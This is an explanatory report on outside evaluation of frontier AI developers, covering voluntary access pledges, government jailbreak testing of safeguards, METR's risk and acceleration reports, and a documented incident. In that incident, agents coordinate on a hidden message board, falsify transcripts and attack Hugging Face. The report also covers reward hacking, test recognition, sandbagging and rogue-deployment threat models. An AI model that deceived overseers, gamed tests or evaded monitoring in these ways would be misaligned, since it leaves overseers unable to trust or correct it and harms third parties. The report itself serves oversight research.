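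OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access the same day. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, also responded favourably to Amodei's plan, according to Karpf.

On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a name that refers to AI in general. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the main promises were that each company would set up strong internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess whether they worked, and create a board committee to consider the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text allowed that these steps might later become law.

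The Accord covered more companies than the pledges by Amodei and Altman, but its promise of an auditor was weaker, because an auditor can assess a company's controls without having anything like an employee's access. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, objected to relying on the companies at all, arguing that recent firings at OpenAI showed the dangers of self-policing.

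### How far the companies had kept their promises by December

| Company | Promise in September | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Permanent employee-like access, plus the Accord | A METR team had begun work and published an assessment, with much of the evidence removed |
| OpenAI | Employee-like access, plus the Accord | Four organisations had signed up to a pilot with narrower access |
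| Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX | The Accord | They had agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December |

Anthropic announced METR's access on 15 October, only about five weeks after Amodei's essay. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to Sizov (2026), in *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "Under the Hood"*, a report in Ukrainian. Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on similar risks.

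The promise of no editorial control is harder to assess. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but a company that can remove most of the evidence for a report's conclusions still has considerable influence over how convincing those conclusions are. It's also too early to say whether the access will be permanent.

OpenAI's arrangements were more disputed. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the four assessors had very narrow access and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

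OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. The resources offered include source code, training data and unreleased versions of models.

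Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks it plausibly satisfies the Accord, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. That seems right. OpenAI is sharing much more than it did when outsiders tested only nearly finished models, but the evaluators, unlike most employees, need permission to talk to most of the staff. The pilot could still lead to the access that Altman promised.

Altman's pledge also shows a weakness in Amodei's race to the top. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise within a day, then took two months to announce a narrower programme. A company can copy a promise much more easily than the practice, and the public may not notice the difference unless people like Von Arx examine the terms.

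The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that all six companies then agreed to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety monitoring team and announce a plan for technical safety controls by 31 December. They also agreed to set minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim to have an independent board committee meet by the same date. These promises are still voluntary, and the companies set no date for the auditors to finish their work. A company could meet the deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract, even if the auditor later gets to see very little.

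## What have outside evaluators found, and what changed?

The British government's testers at UK AISI have found vulnerabilities in every AI system they examined, according to their *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Developers have fixed many of the faults that outsiders reported. It is much harder to find a case where an outside finding changed whether or when a company released a model.

### Safeguards that government testers broke

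In May 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began trying to get past OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse of its models. The work covered ChatGPT Agent, released in July, and GPT-5, released in August, and the two teams met about once a week. According to OpenAI, AISI received unreleased versions of the safeguards, models without some of their protections, the company's internal rules on biological misuse, and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also turned off the system that would normally have banned the testers' accounts.

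AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that get a model to answer a whole class of forbidden requests. It submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI changed its software, corrected how it enforced some policies and retrained some of its classifiers, the automated filters that detect dangerous requests. AISI then attacked the new version. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated methods and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned real attackers before they succeeded. This is one of the best-supported successes because AISI tested the repairs itself.

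CAISI, the American institute, had early access to ChatGPT Agent but found two vulnerabilities in it only after the release. An attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers. It then combined them with a way of hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

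Both institutes also tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, its filters against jailbreaks, before and after the company released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They could see the filters' scores as they worked and practise on unprotected models. One universal jailbreak disguised harmful exchanges so well that the company redesigned the whole safeguard instead of patching it, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). This was a bigger change than any single repair OpenAI described.

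In a later test, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had identified for the test. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. The public therefore doesn't know whether the updates worked.

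According to the security company Penligent, which cites OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 system card*, AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched. OpenAI reproduced the specific attacks and took measures against them, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

Safeguards have become harder to beat, at least for some kinds of request. UK AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that the newer one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak. Outside testers aren't solely responsible for improvements like this. OpenAI reports more than 5,000 hours of other testing on its biological safeguards, some of it by its own staff.

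### OpenAI's gpt-oss experiments

When METR reviewed OpenAI's experiments on gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI took much of METR's advice about how to run them but did not disclose how it would judge the results. OpenAI was testing whether retraining could bring the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. High is one of the danger thresholds in OpenAI's safety policy.

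METR and other reviewers received an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial of the method on a different model, o4-mini. They could also question the researchers. OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain, and METR did not assess whether releasing the model was a good idea.

METR (2025) made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent.

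| METR's urgent recommendation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Check that ProtocolQA, a biology test, gives reliable results | Found that an earlier version overstated performance, fixed it and retested every model |
| Train the model on material more like that test | Added laboratory protocols with deliberate errors |
| Show how results change when the model gets more computing power to answer | Published this for one test |
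| State what skills, data and computing power the imagined attacker has | Defined them in the paper |
| Separate refusals from a real lack of ability | Published results for a version trained only to stop refusing |
| Publish clear criteria for calling a model High | Did not publish them |

An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, every one except ProtocolQA, so a modest error in ProtocolQA could have affected whether OpenAI classed a model as High.

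OpenAI said it had adopted nine of the 17 recommendations. METR's table lists eight as implemented, probably because METR considered the request for clear criteria only partly addressed. OpenAI accepted five of the seven suggestions for getting the best performance out of the model, but only two of the six for additional tests.

The missing criteria are a serious gap. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it didn't share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. Outsiders can see that the experiment improved, but they can't tell how close the model came to the thresholds or whether the thresholds were sensible.

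### METR's report on four companies

For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR studied the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026. METR could read the models' raw chains of thought, and the companies supplied private information about how they used and monitored AI and how fast it was improving.

METR assessed whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It grouped the evidence under means, motive and opportunity.

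To assess the agents' means, METR used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges (one was to hack METR's own infrastructure) and the companies' accounts of how they used agents. Agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting what an adversary would do.

The evidence on agents' motives came largely from real incidents, some of which the companies had reported privately. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions so that they could finish or appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power.

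The models' opportunity to misbehave depended on the companies' safeguards. The companies' monitoring had caught many instances of bad behaviour, and the models needed to reason in readable language to do hard tasks, which made their reasoning useful to monitors. But the quality of the monitoring varied. METR tested Anthropic's internal systems for three weeks and found weaknesses, though it thought the models of the time would have struggled to exploit them.

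METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a priority. METR expected the risk to become substantially more worrying within months.

Later events supported the prediction. About seven weeks after METR published the report, OpenAI's agents began organising the attack on Hugging Face. They cooperated for days without OpenAI understanding what they were doing, though this wasn't quite a rogue deployment because the company had started the agents.

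The report's effect on the four companies is less clear. In its summaries, METR praises them for taking part but doesn't name any safeguard that a company changed as a result. Because the report avoided comparing the companies, outsiders also had no particular company to press for improvements.

### Six days inside OpenAI

During the July incident, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent must use a particular software flaw to retrieve hidden data. Some exercises were impossible, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They found one another through a shared software store and used it as a message board. OpenAI did not learn that the agents had broken into Hugging Face until a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

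OpenAI then brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, who spent six days on site over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they worked from the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. The team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

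Outside evaluators found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts this with the earlier belief that one or two agents were responsible.

The agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the exercises were scored. They had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they expected the scoring program to check whether they had obtained them in the intended way. The program made no such check, so the attack on Hugging Face could not have improved their scores. About 7% of the transcripts also contained false records, because agents had found a way to run one command while appearing to run another. The investigators saw only small trials of this technique, but admitted they might have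 missed more skilful uses.

The return visits gave the investigators much more evidence. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a set of 1,196, some of which they already had. METR says OpenAI's willingness to do this greatly strengthened the report. A report written after the planned two days would have rested on less than a quarter of the transcripts they eventually received.

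OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything the investigators read came from 7 July or later. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, where agents had used unauthorised message boards since May. They also did not examine the agents' later break-in at OpenAI, how well the company's safeguards had worked, or its plans to prevent a repeat. They could not question the main model involved because OpenAI had cut off access to it.

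Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and the three investigators could not have read them all in six days. They handed much of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that about 5% of the agents in the attack were running on. The investigators caught these assistants making mistakes and being too charitable to the agents they were reading about, and couldn't rule out that the assistants had misled them on purpose.

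METR had estimated that a full investigation, including the causes in training, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The August report is good evidence about what the agents did that week, but much weaker evidence about why OpenAI's training produced a model that would do it.

After the incident, OpenAI quarantined the main model, delayed its largest reinforcement learning runs, isolated its test environments more strictly and put more computing power into monitoring models' reasoning, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Most of these changes probably owe more to the attack and OpenAI's own inquiry than to METR, which was not asked to assess them. METR's clearest contribution was telling the public how large and well organised the attack had been.

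### Has an outside finding stopped a release?

No published case seems to show a developer delaying or cancelling a release because of a third-party evaluator's finding. The closest case involved a government and a company that was not a neutral outsider.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. Two days later, Amazon gave the White House a report describing how its researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. At least five other companies called officials. The government asked Anthropic to withdraw the model and, when that failed, imposed export controls on 12 June, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The controls barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality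 in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Fable returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic also promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release.

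Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models, so it doesn't count as a third-party evaluator. The seriousness of its finding is also in dispute. Anthropic reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the one piece of attack code in the report. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's request, thought the government's reaction was far out of proportion. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the law to set out a fair and transparent process.

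A government that acts on an outside evaluator's finding can therefore take a model off the market within about a day, even if the finding isn't especially strong and the developer disagrees with it.

In August, OpenAI also paused parts of its work on its Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over hacking risks. The article doesn't name an outside evaluator as the cause. In its November 2025 account of external testing, OpenAI wrote that outside assessments had shaped its decisions about releasing models, but in its most detailed example, the gpt-oss review, the advice changed an experiment.

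The lack of delays doesn't prove that companies ignore evaluators. Sometimes the evaluator finds little reason to delay a release. After testing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, METR called it a low-risk incremental improvement with respect to automated AI research and models copying themselves. In other cases, the developer can fix a problem before the planned release date.

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 after addressing the universal jailbreaks it knew about, although AISI kept finding new ones and expected more. This suggests that evaluators' findings don't always determine whether a model is released. OpenAI could answer that AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, so a developer that waited for a perfect result would never release anything. That's fair, but it makes it important for developers to say beforehand how bad a result would have to be to delay a release.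 OpenAI did not publish such a standard for gpt-oss even after METR asked for one.

Timing also limits what evaluators can affect. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the access periods that companies have disclosed and notes that many models had outside testing of unknown length. Some assessments, such as METR's November report on Anthropic, come after the fact by design. Tests tied to a release would also have missed the main model in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never intended to release it. Apollo Research's Marius Hobbhahn wrote in a post, quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm."

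### When a model recognises the test

A good result is weaker evidence if the model could tell that it was in a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *r* of real tasks, recognises a share *a* of tests, and always behaves well when it recognises one. If the tests otherwise resemble real tasks, evaluators will measure a misbehaviour rate of

*r(1 − a)*.

In an invented example, two models each misbehave in 10% of real tasks but never in tests they recognise. The older model recognises 20% of tests, so evaluators see it misbehave in 8% of all tests. The newer one recognises 80%, so they see it misbehave in only 2%. The newer model looks four times safer even though it is no safer for its users.

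Evaluators can't reliably estimate *a* by counting remarks like the ones Apollo Research saw from Gemini 4 Argon, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. The problem extends beyond one developer. According to FoxxeLabs' *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warned in February that models had learned to distinguish tests from real use.

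Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were doing an exercise, and some had read the paper describing it. They kept going because they were trying to meet a scoring rule that OpenAI's version of the exercise didn't use. OpenAI calls reasoning about how a test works "metagaming". The consequences can reach well beyond the test. In July, agents in one of UK AISI's own exercises also acted against what the institute calls "real people and organisations".

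Cheating also makes measurements of ability harder to interpret. METR estimated the length of task, in hours of human work, that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, according to the technology news site eWeek (2026). METR doesn't consider its test reliable at the higher figure. The lower figure is probably the better guide to how much useful work the model can do, but the ability to cheat through such tasks may itself make a model dangerous.

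Evaluators can rely less on staged tests by studying what models do in ordinary use. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR gave real incidents more weight than artificial demonstrations of bad behaviour. But someone has to notice an incident and understand it first. One OpenAI team saw agents using a message board in late May, and the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July still didn't know how significant it was. If the agents had become better at falsifying their transcripts, even a careful reader might have missed it.

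### What the published record leaves out

Most evaluations don't lead to a detailed public report, so a count of successes and failures can include only the published cases. When Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* appeared, AISI had tested 22 unnamed models but published only two detailed evaluations. Its testers had made 1.8 million attempts to break safeguards and identified more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. Readers can't match those behaviours to particular companies or find out how many the companies fixed.

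Developers also have a lot of control over which cases become public. OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their work with the two institutes on the same day in September 2025, and they reported a fix for nearly every specific fault they described. A company has little reason to publicize a fault it decided not to fix. Brundage and colleagues warn that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use private information, and that outsiders can rarely tell whether someone softened or withheld a bad result. In METR's four-company pilot, a participant could have left without the public knowing.

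The published record may also omit successes. A company that delayed a launch because of an evaluator's warning might prefer not to announce it, and the evaluator might not be allowed to. Published cases are therefore not enough to estimate how often outside findings change a developer's plans.

Readers would learn more if developers routinely listed the advice they rejected. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* does this in an appendix that separately lists the outside recommendations it implemented and those it did not adopt.

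## What access and disclosure make a finding believable?

Most readers of an outside evaluation can't repeat it, so they have to trust that the evaluator saw the right things, tested them well and was free to report what it found. An evaluator with full access can still run a poor test, and even a good test is of little use to the public if the company removes the results. When METR's staff moved into Anthropic's offices, Hugging Face policy chief Irene Solaiman said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

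### From outside queries to company records

An evaluator with an ordinary user's access can show that a model misbehaves, but can't easily show that it doesn't. If a model misbehaved 1% of the time, the chance of it behaving well in 300 separate trials would be about 5% (0.99 to the power of 300), so an evaluator who sees 300 clean trials can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower. Similarly, *n* clean trials give about the same confidence that the rate is below roughly 3/*n*. But even at a rate of half a percent, a company whose agents carried out a million tasks a day would see about 5,000 failures daily. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use, which isn't true if the model recognises them as tests.

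Outside queries can also miss an ability that the model has. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), a guide to testing capabilities and safeguards, gives an example from the British institute's hacking exercises. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, so an evaluator limited to the smaller budget would have underestimated the danger. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so even those tests did not establish the limit.

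Reading a model's reasoning can change how an evaluator interprets a good result. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly if it knew that high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. The model scored 100% on two versions of the test, so its answers showed no sign of holding back. But in 52% of the samples, its reasoning contained at least moderate signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested, compared with none of the comparison samples. That suspicion is a reason to be cautious about the scores, and an evaluator who saw only the answers would have missed it.

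A model's written output may leave out some of what affected its answer. An evaluator who can examine the model's internal activity may find signs of dishonesty that are missing from the text, although no method yet reliably reveals a model's intentions. Training data and checkpoints help an evaluator work out whether training rewarded bad behaviour and when the behaviour first appeared.

Testing a model can't answer some questions about the company that made it. Benchmark scores for unreleased models helped METR see that Anthropic was speeding up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could have argued that the rate of progress hadn't changed apart from a single jump. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.) Anthropic also told METR when each model became available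 to most of its employees. Brinsa explains that those dates put models Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones.

Staff can explain what the records mean and mention things that nobody wrote down. For its review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, METR (2025) received internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. Interviews help an evaluator work out what to ask for next, but they can't replace measurement. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast. Both figures could be right, because a researcher who sets up experiments much faster may still have to wait for a training run. An evaluator who had only talked to staff might have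 mistaken their figure for the rate at which the models were improving.

A company can also shape the result by choosing which files to hand over. Anthropic could decline individual requests during METR's autumn assessment. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR began with transcripts that OpenAI had selected and got most of the evidence only after pointing out the gaps. The main advantage of employee-like access is that an evaluator who can search the company's systems directly can much more easily notice when something is missing.

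### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade audits by how much confidence they support. An audit reaches a higher level when the auditor sees more of the company and relies less on what the company says.

AAL-1, the short audit of a single system, is close to the best current practice. The auditor reads some non-public information but has to trust the company about much of the rest. A good result means a competent outsider looked for a short time and found no serious problem. Readers learn little about the company's other systems, or about what it does after the auditor leaves.

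AAL-2 covers the organisation as well as its models. The added interviews, records and monitoring make it harder for a problem to stay hidden through accident or carelessness, because the different kinds of evidence have to be consistent. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 are meant to hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. AAL-4 would be strong enough to support a treaty between countries that don't trust each other. Neither level is feasible yet. An auditor would have to know that the records were complete, that the model it tested was the one the company was using, and that no other training run was hidden from it. Checking this without relying on the company's own software or exposing its secrets would take technology and trained auditors that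 don't exist.

METR's work at Anthropic in autumn 2026 had some of the depth of AAL-2, since it took eleven weeks and drew on internal records and interviews. But it was much narrower, covering the speed of Anthropic's research and not the company's safety practices as a whole. The levels mainly describe how much the auditor can be sure of. Readers may have far less assurance than the auditor if the company removes much of the evidence before publication.

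### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

When outsiders tested GPT-5 in 2025, their contracts let OpenAI decide whether they could publish anything. The autumn 2026 arrangements give evaluators more freedom. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI's four assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

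| Arrangement | Team and duration | Scope | Company's power over the report | Can the evaluator disclose redactions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Risks from the company's models and practices | No veto; can redact sensitive information | Yes, and whether a finding depends on them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | No veto; can redact confidential information and request a delay | Yes, and how they affect the conclusions |
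| METR at OpenAI | Unclear | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a study of its monitoring planned | Same as for Apollo | Part of METR's usual approach |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on site; team size unclear | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Same as for Apollo | Unclear |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | What happens inside models during training | Same as for Apollo | Unclear |

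Delaying publication briefly gives a company time to fix a weakness before attackers read about it, but a long delay can make the finding useless, because the company may have moved on to a more capable model. METR's assessment of Anthropic came out on 5 November, a week after the work ended, so delay was not much of a problem.

The difference in scope probably matters more than any difference in the publishing terms. At OpenAI, METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only within one training run and the access the two sides have agreed on. If the evidence pointed to a problem in another run, METR would need OpenAI's permission to follow it. OpenAI gives each assessor the access its evaluation needs. This is a reasonable way to protect secrets, but an evaluator has to know what it needs before it has seen much.

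Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, go into the most detail about redaction. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the removal affects its conclusions and how well readers can judge them. It will also list the questions it couldn't assess.

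Apollo also needs OpenAI's formal attestation, or independent support, to publish what it learns from the company's employees. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week in October. Apollo could check the system's logs for a gap and, if it found one, report it, subject to the usual redactions. If the logs were missing or Apollo couldn't access them, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declined, readers could learn that Apollo had asked for an attestation and not received one, but they might not learn about the reported shutdown.

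The rule has some merit, because people misremember, exaggerate and repeat rumours, and a formal attestation makes the company responsible for a statement that might otherwise be one employee's opinion. But a company may be reluctant to attest to the facts the public most needs. METR could use interviews more freely in its report on Anthropic, subject to redaction. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more of them. Under Apollo's terms, METR would have needed an attestation or other evidence to publish even that comment.

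### METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic

METR wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. Its staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and held around fifteen interviews. Anthropic supplied figures on training, computing power, headcount and AI use, along with its forecasts for a future model. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

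Most of the team thought that Anthropic's models were probably getting better at well-specified tasks at roughly double the pace of the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Well-specified tasks have clear instructions and a result that a program or another model can grade. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Much of the public evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In METR's main analysis, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions, such as a different spread of task difficulty, METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

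When METR added models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Neither METR nor its readers could tell which explanation was right.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If Anthropic was working at twice its old rate, AI would have added 0.8 of the old rate and everything else 0.2. If it was working at only 1.3 times the old rate, AI would have added 0.24. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the change was due to AI, so METR's 80% is best treated as an informed guess.

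Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, holding back Anthropic's progress. This may be the most worrying conclusion, since it suggests the acceleration could continue. It is also one of the hardest to check, because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

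METR opened the report by disclosing that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose this and to say whether any finding depended significantly on the missing evidence. It marked the affected passages and published its table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But it couldn't describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to hide.

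The benchmark analysis alone gives roughly the same estimate of Anthropic's speed as METR's overall judgement. The analysis gives 1.9, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across methods, while METR settled on about two, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible. The hidden evidence therefore doesn't seem to have moved the central estimate far. Readers depend much more on METR for what caused the acceleration and how long it might last. METR itself wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

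It's harder to infer whether the missing evidence was more alarming than the rest, because much of it was ambiguous and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to put it together. Mowshowitz thinks METR was implying that the full case for acceleration was stronger than the part it could publish, and he may be right. After reading the finished report, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR itself said only that the July models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

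Some reasons to trust the finding don't depend on the hidden evidence. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so it wasn't just confirming what it already believed. METR also wrote that Anthropic's August public report had, overall, understated the acceleration, which an evaluator trying to please the company would probably have left out.

Anthropic's agreement with the findings is weaker support. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to Brinsa. He also accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But Anthropic was two weeks away from selling shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that a company's products are improving quickly. Regulators may react differently, so it isn't obvious which answer would have suited Anthropic best.

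### Three sets of principles

Evaluators and companies have begun to write down what a credible evaluation requires. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter addresses the terms on which companies give evaluators access. Apollo's plan for its work at OpenAI shows how to organise an assessment around specific claims. OpenAI's playbook covers how to run a test and report the result.

| | AI Evaluator Forum | Apollo's plan | OpenAI's playbook |
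|---|---|---|---|
| What to examine | Systems, serious incidents and company practices | Four claims about models subverting their developer | Capabilities and safeguards |
| Access | Equivalent to that of highly privileged employees | Selected models, training data, records and researchers | Reasoning and other intermediate material where the test needs it |
| Staff | Candid one-to-one conversations | Findings need attestation or independent support | Not covered |
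| Withheld evidence | Time-limited redactions for a few listed reasons | Redaction of confidential information, with an explanation of its effects | Detailed reporting, subject to security and confidentiality |

The Forum sets five minimum conditions. Evaluators should be independent of the company, open about their methods, findings and access, safe from retaliation, and able to see what the company's own senior risk assessors see. Several organisations with different views and skills should take part. The Forum also wants evaluators to be able to speak to the company's board promptly and without a filter, so a board member could act on evidence that the public can't see.

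Apollo will assess four claims:

1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developer.
2. Strong tests do not lead the model to attempt subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. Anyone monitoring the model's reasoning would be able to detect subversion.

The last claim affects how much the second and third are worth. Suppose an evaluator starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that models have attempted subversion inside the company, and then searches the records and finds nothing. If the search would have caught an attempt 90% of the time, the chance falls to about 2%. If it would have caught one only 30% of the time, the chance is still about 15%. In general, with a starting probability *p* and a detection rate *d*, the probability after a clean search is

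*p(1 − d)/(1 − pd)*.

In its playbook, OpenAI asks evaluators to state what kind of claim a test supports. A test might estimate the most a model can do, compare several models, or measure how well a safeguard resists attack. Each needs a different harness, OpenAI's term for the prompts, tools, memory and other software around a model. To find a model's limits, an evaluator should choose the strongest harness that a capable user would reasonably use. To compare models fairly, the evaluator should give each one the same harness or fixed set of harnesses, though this may understate what some can do.

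The playbook also lists things that can distort a result. A model might exploit a flaw in the scoring, refuse the task, have seen the answers before, be given an impossible task, or underperform on purpose. METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to about 6 once reviewers excluded the successes that came from gaming the test. Cheating later affected its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol as well.

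OpenAI also recommends reporting the cost per success where possible. If an attack works 5% of the time and each attempt costs $20, an attacker who can keep trying will pay an average of $400 per success. A reader who saw only the success rate might think the danger was small.

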